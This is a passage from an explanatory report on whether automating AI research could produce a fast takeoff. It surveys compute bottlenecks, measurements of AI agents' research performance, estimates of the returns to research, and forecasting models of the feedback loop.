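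But most of these deliveries would come too late for a fast takeoff. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimated that the factories would need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. At the more recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, computing capacity doubles in about seven months. In a year-long takeoff, a company could benefit from one or two such doublings, but from hardly any factories whose construction began after the takeoff started.

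The delays might shrink as AI improves. Davidson and colleagues describe a "rapid" scenario in which software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to make chips. They cite fruit flies as evidence that physics allows this. A pair can produce about 200 adults in eight days, so the total computing power of their brains doubles roughly every day. They caution that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can, and that flexible computing power might take longer to make.

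The flies also reached that speed through a very long series of physical trials. A company that wants to build chip factories faster would have to test its methods by building some. If the first factory took three years and each later one took half as long as the one before, building three in succession would take more than five years. Better simulation could shorten the series, and building several factories at once would let the company compare more methods, but it would still have to finish at least one before it knew whether the new method worked.

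## What AI agents achieve when they run the experiments

AI agents do best at experiments that return a clear score within minutes. For example, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

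Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Real training runs will not become 52 times as fast, because engineers have already optimised the code for them. The comparison between the two models is more informative, since both started from the same code.

### Why cheap feedback helps

In Anthropic's test, the agent doesn't have to choose a goal, judge whether a result matters, or know whether an improvement would hold for a larger model. It can make many attempts, so it can succeed even if most of its ideas are bad.

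*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a similar case. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training of a small language model. Each test took about five minutes on one H100 chip. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20 (fewer than 3%), which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. If each test had taken a day, the same search would have lasted almost two years.

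Agents can also design experiments for a more open problem if people define how to score the results. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to investigate how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, and their time would have cost about $12,000 at $150 an hour. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the agents' result in these small experiments did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

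### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) compares AI agents with people using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR measured the horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, whose contributors had been improving the code for almost two years.

To find out how much work an improvement takes, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They had spent about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8% of the training time, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record. After METR corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate, the result was 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. This price hardly changed while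 the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The contributors said their tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas had become harder to find.

METR then gave six AI models about $10,000 each to spend over five days on their own thinking and on experiments with 32 H100 chips. They started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran each of the agents' solutions at least 40 times.

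Some of the apparent progress disappeared. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement, and the other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The two best were GPT-5.5, which made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. At METR's price, a person would have made it about 4% faster for $10,000.

METR repeated the calculation with a lower and a higher price for human work. At the horizon the agent's gain equals the person's, so dividing the horizon by the price of 1% also shows how much the agent had gained by then:

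| Price of a 1% gain by a person | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain by then | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Opus 4.8 gained 1.32% with its first $3,300 and only another 0.12% with the next $11,100. A person would have gained more than 4% with that $11,100.

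METR may have underestimated the cost of human work. One contributor estimated that he had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. Counting that time would roughly double the price of a 1% gain and raise Opus 4.8's horizon to about $7,000.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs. The two contributors had used much less compute, about $280 per record, and one of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. METR thinks its setup encouraged waste because the agents always had 32 chips available. But cheaper experiments would not have helped the agents much. Even if Opus 4.8 had made every gain at a fifth of the cost, its horizon would have stayed below $4,000, because its gains levelled off at about 1.5%.

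On this problem, then, the agents ran short of good ideas before they ran short of compute. But one NanoGPT run costs less than 50 cents at $2 per chip-hour, while METR notes that developers may need millions of dollars of compute to test how a new pretraining method performs in a frontier model.

Most of the agents' ideas were small adjustments. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, largely by changing numerical settings. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas acceptable, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. He rejected some that worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before the end. His favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying how long each training step took.

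Agents also manage their budgets poorly. *Expenditure horizon* reports that agents often declared a task finished too early and were prompted to continue. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two longer projects in which the agents could check their remaining money, chips and time at any moment. In both projects, the agents left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. In one, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never revised its plan again, although it had 110 hours left.

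Agents can achieve more with the same budget by choosing better experiments. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), a separate model helped agents decide which pieces of code were worth running. These agents took about 15 hours to match what unguided agents achieved in 24. The best training forecasts achieved about the same saving.

### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty explain the agents' diminishing returns with a model of apple picking. A robot costs less to run than a person and picks faster at first, but it reaches only the lower branches. Once those are bare, the person can continue to the top of the tree.

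Let b be the share of possible improvements that agents can find, X the spending on people and Y the spending on agents. People find the remaining improvements at a rate p, and agents find those within their reach at a rate a. The share still undiscovered is:

b × e^(−pX − aY) + (1 − b) × e^(−pX)

The first term covers the improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. For illustration, suppose that agents can find 30% of the improvements and are ten times as fast per dollar as people, with a at 1 and p at 0.1 per $1,000:

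| Budget | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone | Found by agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% | 27% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% | 67% |

The last column shows the best way to divide the money. The company spends its first $1,350 on agents, after which people find more per extra dollar. Agents are very useful at the start, but with a budget of $10,000, using them raises the total only from 63% to 67%.

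Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run leaves few easy improvements for the second. An agent also achieves less on code that other agents have already improved. METR's agents started from a NanoGPT record that already included some AI contributions, which may have shortened the agents' horizons. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could do the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work on an optimisation problem. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 is equivalent to about 22 hours of work at $150 an hour.

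In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents brings a one-time jump in progress, rather than the permanent speedup found in most models of AI research. Progress then depends on people again until the next generation can make improvements that the last one couldn't. Frequent releases could make these jumps look like smooth growth.

The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, and it assumes that human discoveries do not open up new improvements for agents to find. It also defines a low apple as anything an agent can find, so it can describe where agents stop but not predict it. The speedrun gives the model limited support. Two of the four records credited to agents by April 2026 saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the training time, compared with 21% for Muon. METR classed all four as shallow or moderate ideas, but recent human records looked much the same. Shallow ideas can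 also add up, and together with moderate ones they account for about a 21-fold speed-up out of the speedrun's total of 31-fold, though many of the early ones brought in methods already known elsewhere.

### Whether discoveries have sped up

If agents were making research much faster, public records should show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for an acceleration around January 2026 and found a sharp one in computer security. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Discoveries in mathematics also seemed to be accelerating. But none of seven records of algorithmic progress showed clear acceleration. These included the NanoGPT speedrun and the chess program Stockfish, which has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013.

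Easy checking alone can't explain the difference, because a computer can test whether a program is faster or a chess player is stronger about as easily as it can confirm a security flaw. METR suggests that people may have spent much more money on using AI to find vulnerabilities, or that AI may be better at it. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported that its AlphaEvolve agent made an important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. Some companies also restrict how much their public models can help with frontier AI development, so outsiders may see less progress than the companies do.

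### Surveys, trials and lines of code

Most estimates of uplift inside companies are self-reported. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the survey's estimates as 1.4-fold to 2-fold. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated AI's help before. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and found signs that the highest estimates were too high.

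In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was higher there, at about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have allowed for such biases.

Randomised trials avoid relying on people's impressions, but they have become hard to run. METR's first trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. METR (2026) called the new results unreliable because more developers had declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. The newer trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI, since the developers who declined may be those who gain the most from it, whereas surveys probably overestimate it.

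Counting lines of code doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but it measures only quantity. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The extra code may also be worth less than the code people would have written anyway. If a researcher writes the most useful program first and each further program is worth half as much as the one before, eight programs are worth only about twice as much as one. One example of extra code is the more than 800 fixes Claude made in April 2026, which reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic lists such clean-up among the work that would not have happened without AI.

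Even useful code may have to wait for human review and available chips, so research speeds up less than coding does. Surveys that ask people about their own output don't measure these delays.

### Agents and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how its research staff use agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, about half a day's pay at $150 an hour, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

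The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. But its compute supply had also grown a great deal since 2025, so nobody can tell from this record how much of the increase came from agents and how much from extra chips. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

People still guide much of the work. They had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a very small share of what the agents wrote, and people decide which ideas to pursue.

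In August, OpenAI imposed new security restrictions on work with its Astra model, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning for models of that class fell by 59.2% within a week. Researchers quickly used more chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline. They evidently had other runs worth doing, as one would expect if compute were scarce. But the data show only that the chips stayed in use, so the replacement runs may have been much less valuable.

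### Trials that would separate labour from compute

When a company adds agents and chips at the same time, it can't tell from its records how much each contributed. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments to find out. One is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much algorithmic progress each makes. If researchers with few chips did almost as well as the rest, compute would not be much of a bottleneck. Another is to test how well methods discovered in small training runs work in large ones. A third is to vary algorithms and data separately, to measure how much of past progress came from better data. Ho and Whitfill accept that tests at frontier scale would need as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

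Gundlach and colleagues have since compared how algorithms perform at different model sizes, though only on very small models. Nobody seems to have run the trial that would give human researchers random compute budgets. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking companies for a trial of this kind, though they noted it would be expensive.

The differences between the groups would also have to be large. With labour's share of spending at one third, the CES formula predicts these changes in research effort when a team receives more labour but no more compute:

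| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 1.3 times | 3.0 times | 16 times |

Doubling a team's size would be a very poor test of σ, because the three predictions are so close that ordinary differences between teams would hide the gaps between them. A hundredfold increase would separate the predictions clearly, but no company can hire that many researchers for a trial. A company could instead cut a team's compute to a hundredth. Under the formula, research effort would then fall to 1.5%, 4.6% or 16% of its normal level, depending on σ.

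Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers, which would make even a hundredfold increase in labour affordable. The result would apply to agents with their present weaknesses, and some of the extra agents would duplicate one another's work. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. But because these questions are about doublings, the answers would need to be very precise to distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 2.

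*RSIGym* (2026), a tool for small trials with agents, charges an agent for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops any training run when the money runs out. Researchers can vary the budget while keeping the agent and the problem the same, and measure how much a larger budget improves the results. Repeating this with more agents would show whether extra labour can make up for a smaller budget, at least on small problems.

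The most recent trial with people varied the AI instead of the compute. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. This design can measure how much a better model helps with one task. If METR also randomized compute budgets, giving some participants a hundredth as much as others, the same design could begin to measure σ.

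## Whether self-improvement would sustain itself

AI could make research four times as fast without starting an intelligence explosion, because progress could speed up and then slow down again. Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to bring the next one sooner.

### Estimates of r

Most research on this question tries to estimate r, the returns to research. The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and research effort every 12 months, r is about 1.3.

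Both rates are hard to measure. Eth and Davidson drew mainly on work by Epoch AI, which estimated research effort in image recognition from the number of people publishing on computer vision and deep learning. That work gave a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson give these estimates less weight because most of the programs don't use deep learning and the figure for reinforcement learning measures savings in data rather than computing power.

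They then raised their best guess for r to between 1 and 4. Better fine-tuning and scaffolding multiply the gains from better training, which might double r, and entirely new capabilities might double it again. But doubling r is right only if the number of people working on these other improvements grew no faster than the number working on training.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three subfields, also using publications to measure research effort. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, r is 1.89, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, it is 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, the range is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

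Counting publications misses some of the relevant work. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, which came from computer vision, so a count of papers on language leaves out the people who developed them. Ho and Whitfill suspect that r would be higher if the data on AI companies included academic research, because universities have probably added staff and computing power more slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates measure how much compute it takes to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to run each one.

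Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's levels and nothing else held research back, progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months and that λ, the exponent on research effort in the growth law, is 1.40, although economists usually put it at or below 1. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5. An r above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, even without a shortage of compute.

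Nobody knows how long r would stay above 1, though it must fall as software approaches its limits. Eth and Davidson think those limits may be far away. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. If both numbers are right, training could become about a hundred times as efficient just by matching human learning.

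### When experiments are a separate input

These estimates treat research effort as human labour. Epoch AI cautioned in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that this overstates the case for an intelligence explosion if experiments matter and better software does little to make them cheaper.

Leaving compute out of research effort makes r look higher than it is. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's data, in which staff grew 2.3-fold a year, compute 3.7-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If only staff count as research effort, r is about 1.3. If compute counts too, with a weight of two thirds, research effort grew 3.2-fold a year and r falls below 1, to about 0.96.

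A further correction is necessary when the compute for experiments stops growing. In what economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is exactly 1, progress then accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's weight exceeds 1. With γ as compute's weight, the test is:

r × (1 − γ) > 1

If r is 1.5, the left-hand side is 1.05 when γ is 0.3, so progress accelerates, and 0.75 when γ is 0.5, so progress fades. The table shows the result for other values of r, including the top of Ho and Whitfill's range for language models.

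| r | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1.89 | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 3.21 | 2.25 | 1.61 | 1.07 |

The r in this test should be estimated from data that include compute in research effort. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 1 both meet this condition. The estimates based on publications include only people, as does Tadepalli's recent estimate of 1.07. The table is therefore too favourable to an explosion where it uses estimates of this kind. With an r of 0.96 and a γ of two thirds, the result is only 0.32.

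Eth and Davidson made a rougher correction for fixed hardware, halving their best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2, which is equivalent to setting γ at 0.5. One of their reasons is that each increase in computing power let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to keep searching at a scale where others had already looked. If γ is two thirds, as OpenAI's spending suggests, the corrected range for r is 0.33 to 1.33.

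All these corrections assume that better algorithms don't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute fell as fast as algorithms improved, the test would again be whether r exceeds 1. A smaller reduction may also be enough for progress to accelerate. With γ at two thirds and r at 1.89, progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency increases the number of useful experiments by at least 23%. With r at 1.26, the required increase is 61%. With r at 0.96, even doubling the number of experiments would not be enough.

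Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* doesn't settle which of these cases applies, because its two estimates of σ support opposite answers.

### A condition with people still involved

The test above assumes that AI does all the cognitive work. Cunningham and colleagues developed a test that also applies when people do some of that work. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if staff, compute and other outside inputs did not grow. They call such acceleration self-sustaining, and Chan and colleagues consider it necessary for a software intelligence explosion.

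Suppose a company finds a better algorithm. The algorithm makes its next AI model more capable, the more capable model adds to the company's research effort, and the extra effort produces further improvements in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe each step by an elasticity, here called a response. Progress accelerates if:

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

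Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which makes the return to research, r, equal to 1. Research effort here includes staff, experimental compute and the inference compute used to run AIs that do research.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. In their formula, capability is the exponential of the index, and the response of capability to algorithms is 6.5. (A different scale for capability would change this number and the response of effort to capability in opposite directions, so it wouldn't affect the result.)

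With two of the three factors set at 1 and 6.5, progress accelerates only if one more ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At exactly that rate, 4.5 points would double research effort, which is just enough to keep progress going at the same speed because r is 1. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if replacing the older model with the newer one had made its research 15% more productive.

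No study has measured this response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from the history of Claude. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. They assume that AI had no clear benefit for engineers then, and attribute the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's research staff later reported to those 16 points, which gives a gain of about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then 0.56, a little over half of what the loop would need to sustain itself. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48%.

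The uplift at the end of those 16 points would have had to be nearly 12-fold to reach the threshold.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The calculation uses very few numbers, so the effect of each is easy to see. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Product of the three factors |
|---|---|
| Published estimates | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 1.18 |
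| Capability responds half as much to algorithms | 0.28 |
| AI doubles output instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 |
| AI quadruples labour, which is a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| The fourfold gain came from 9 ECI points | 1.00 |

The result depends most on the speed of algorithmic progress. The threefold rate comes from a study of pretraining up to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. The tenfold estimate would put the product above 1. But if algorithms recently improved that fast, research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year, since companies have greatly increased the compute they use to run AI researchers. If effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, the product would fall below 1 again.

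Better algorithms might raise capability less than more compute does. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the two are interchangeable, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable past algorithms brought larger gains at larger scale. If an algorithm delivers its full benefit only in a bigger training run, a company with a fixed stock of chips would get fewer ECI points from it, and each point would have to add more than 15% to research effort for self-improvement to sustain itself.

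The 9% is the least reliable number. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. It also measures only how much more staff produced, while research effort includes experiments too. In the Cobb-Douglas case, with labour at a third of research effort, quadrupling labour multiplies effort by only 1.6. Staff reported the uplift for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. A small difference between the two models would not change the conclusion, because the fourfold uplift would have to come from no more than 9 points to reach the threshold.

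Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the response of effort to capability, which shows the role of experiments more clearly. It multiplies the value of a smarter AI researcher by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Work from 2023 on the trade-off between training and inference implies that one more ECI point is worth the same as having roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. At 30%, a company would have to spend at least 51% of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, while at 15%, even spending the whole budget on them would fall just short.

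If experiments took two thirds of the budget, at most a third would be left for AI researchers. One ECI point would then raise research effort by no more than 10%, and the product of the three factors could not exceed 0.65. The figures from 2023 are out of date, and a point may be worth more now that models can plan research. If a point were worth 50%, the loop could sustain itself with only 31% of the budget going to AI researchers, so experiments could still take two thirds.

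### Why the response may be rising

The recent gain per point could be much higher than the 9% average over all 16 points. If the first 12 points doubled researchers' output and the last 4 doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but the last 4 would have added about 17% each, which is above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think research productivity has been responding more strongly to improvements in AI. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models were of almost no use to researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, an improvement in AI affects a larger share of it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They conclude that the productivity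 gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

However, the response cannot rise indefinitely if experiments stay a large part of research. Even when AI does all the cognitive work, a better AI researcher improves only labour's contribution to research effort.

Better inference algorithms could also strengthen the loop, by letting a company run more AI researchers on the same chips to improve both training and inference. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop adds to the main one, so the two together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. If research on both kinds of algorithm responds to effort in the same way and r is 1, the two loops total 0.56 plus inference's share of research spending. To sustain an acceleration, that share would have to exceed 44%, which is impossible if experiments take two thirds of the budget. Cunningham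 and colleagues suspect that the second loop is currently weak, because agents' gains in METR's NanoGPT test soon levelled off.

### How revenue could buy more experiments

In practice, a company's stock of chips doesn't stay fixed for long. A better model brings in more revenue or investment, which the company can spend on chips. Some of these chips make the next training run larger, which directly raises capability. Others run more experiments and more AI systems that do research, which leads to better algorithms. Progress could therefore accelerate over several years even if a shortage of experiments would stop an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

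*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this process for the whole economy. The model has a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one research sector helps the others, and a financial one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that AI cannot yet do don't prevent this result if automation spreads fast enough.

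Cunningham and colleagues use a version of this model in which output can also mean the revenue of one AI company. With their numbers, it is possible to work out roughly how strongly revenue would have to respond. Let b be the percentage, written as a decimal, by which one more ECI point raises the company's budget for chips. If r is 1 and compute makes up two thirds of research spending, the condition is:

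0.56 + 6.5b + (2/3 × 6.5b) > 1

The 0.56 is the strength of the self-improvement loop without the effect of extra money. The next term adds the effect of larger training runs, and the last adds that of more experiments and AI researchers. The total exceeds 1 if b is above about 0.04, so progress would accelerate if each point added more than 4% to the budget.

A 4% increase in revenue per ECI point seems achievable. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI data that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and Claude gained at least ten ECI points a year between February 2025 and September 2026. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, each point added up to 11%. For each point to add 4%, better models would have to account for a little over a third of the growth. Revenue also grows because more people hear about AI and companies find new uses for existing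 models.

Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors finance most of AI companies' spending, including on chips, based on what they expect AI to earn. An impressive model can therefore raise a company's budget before it brings in any revenue, but if investors lose confidence, the budget could shrink while the model is still improving.

The formula also assumes that the company can buy more chips without raising their price. One company may be able to do this for a while, but all companies together will run into limits on chip factories and electricity. Local opposition can also slow data centre construction. It led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the US in the first three months of 2026.

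The loop through money still looks weak for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Time is the more important limit for a fast takeoff. The condition shows only whether growth would accelerate, which could happen over many years. Anthropic, for example, buys most of its computing capacity at least a year ahead, so most of the extra chips would arrive too late for a takeoff lasting less than a year.

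### Smarter AI and cheaper AI

The models of r treat a smarter AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli (October 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much AI produces per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, a company gets huge numbers of AI researchers, but they must wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, AI can do almost everything, but the company must spread a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks.

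Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both have to exceed 1. He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires people. After he removes the part of the trend that came from growing training compute, the return is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

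The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values for the inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

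His four sources for that rate give widely different figures. The inference compute needed for a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. Studies of training found yearly improvements of 2.7-fold for language models and 2.5-fold for computer vision. But if he counts only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, the rate is about 9% a year and the return falls to roughly 0.1. An explosion could not then happen on fixed chips unless AI found new kinds of algorithm that didn't need growing compute.

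Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his model but describes it as one of the largest potential bottlenecks. His central estimate of the efficiency return is so close to 1 that even a small role for experiments would bring it below 1. Under the Cobb-Douglas test, this happens when γ is above about 0.07. The efficiency return exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws in his simulation. The range he reports implies that this share would fall to about 22% if γ were one third, 8% if it were one half and 1% if it were two thirds. These reductions apply in full only if better algorithms don't reduce the compute that useful experiments need.

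## How forecasting models count experiments

Forecasters simulate the feedback loop to turn estimates of r into dates and probabilities. In each simulation, they must assume how much the need for experiments slows research. They can treat experimental compute as a fixed input that extra labour can only partly replace, add the time it takes to train each new model, or let better research taste raise the value of every experiment. These choices explain much of the difference between forecasts of takeoff within months and over many years.

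### The first models

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that matched the human brain. Her median date for AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. She assumed that algorithms and chips would improve at steady rates. Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) replaced those rates with growth laws in which progress depends on research effort and AI can add to that effort.

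Research effort in Davidson's model depends on experimental compute, the compute that runs AI workers, and the share of research tasks that AI can do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

With its original settings, Davidson's model forecasts human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI that adds feedback through the wider economy, gives 2034. Davidson and Epoch AI don't claim that their models work well for the period after AI has fully automated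 AI research, when a fast takeoff would happen.

### Fixed compute and the initial jump

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate AI progress from the point when 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace every researcher. Forethought's interviews use the same scenario. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would.

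In this simulation, a year of progress means a year at the recent pace, with half of that progress attributed to better software and half to more compute. Only software improves in the simulation, so making three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

Experimental compute first affects the forecast through the initial speed-up, the factor by which software progress jumps when the AI researchers start work. In one estimate, Davidson and Houlden use the Cobb-Douglas formula and give labour and compute a weight of one half each. Thinking 30 times as fast then multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. With λ at 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

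| Compute's weight | Gain from 30 times as many researchers | Gain from thinking 30 times as fast | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 times | 30 times | 231 times |
| 1/2 | 2.8 times | 5.5 times | 15 times |
| 2/3 | 2.0 times | 3.1 times | 6 times |

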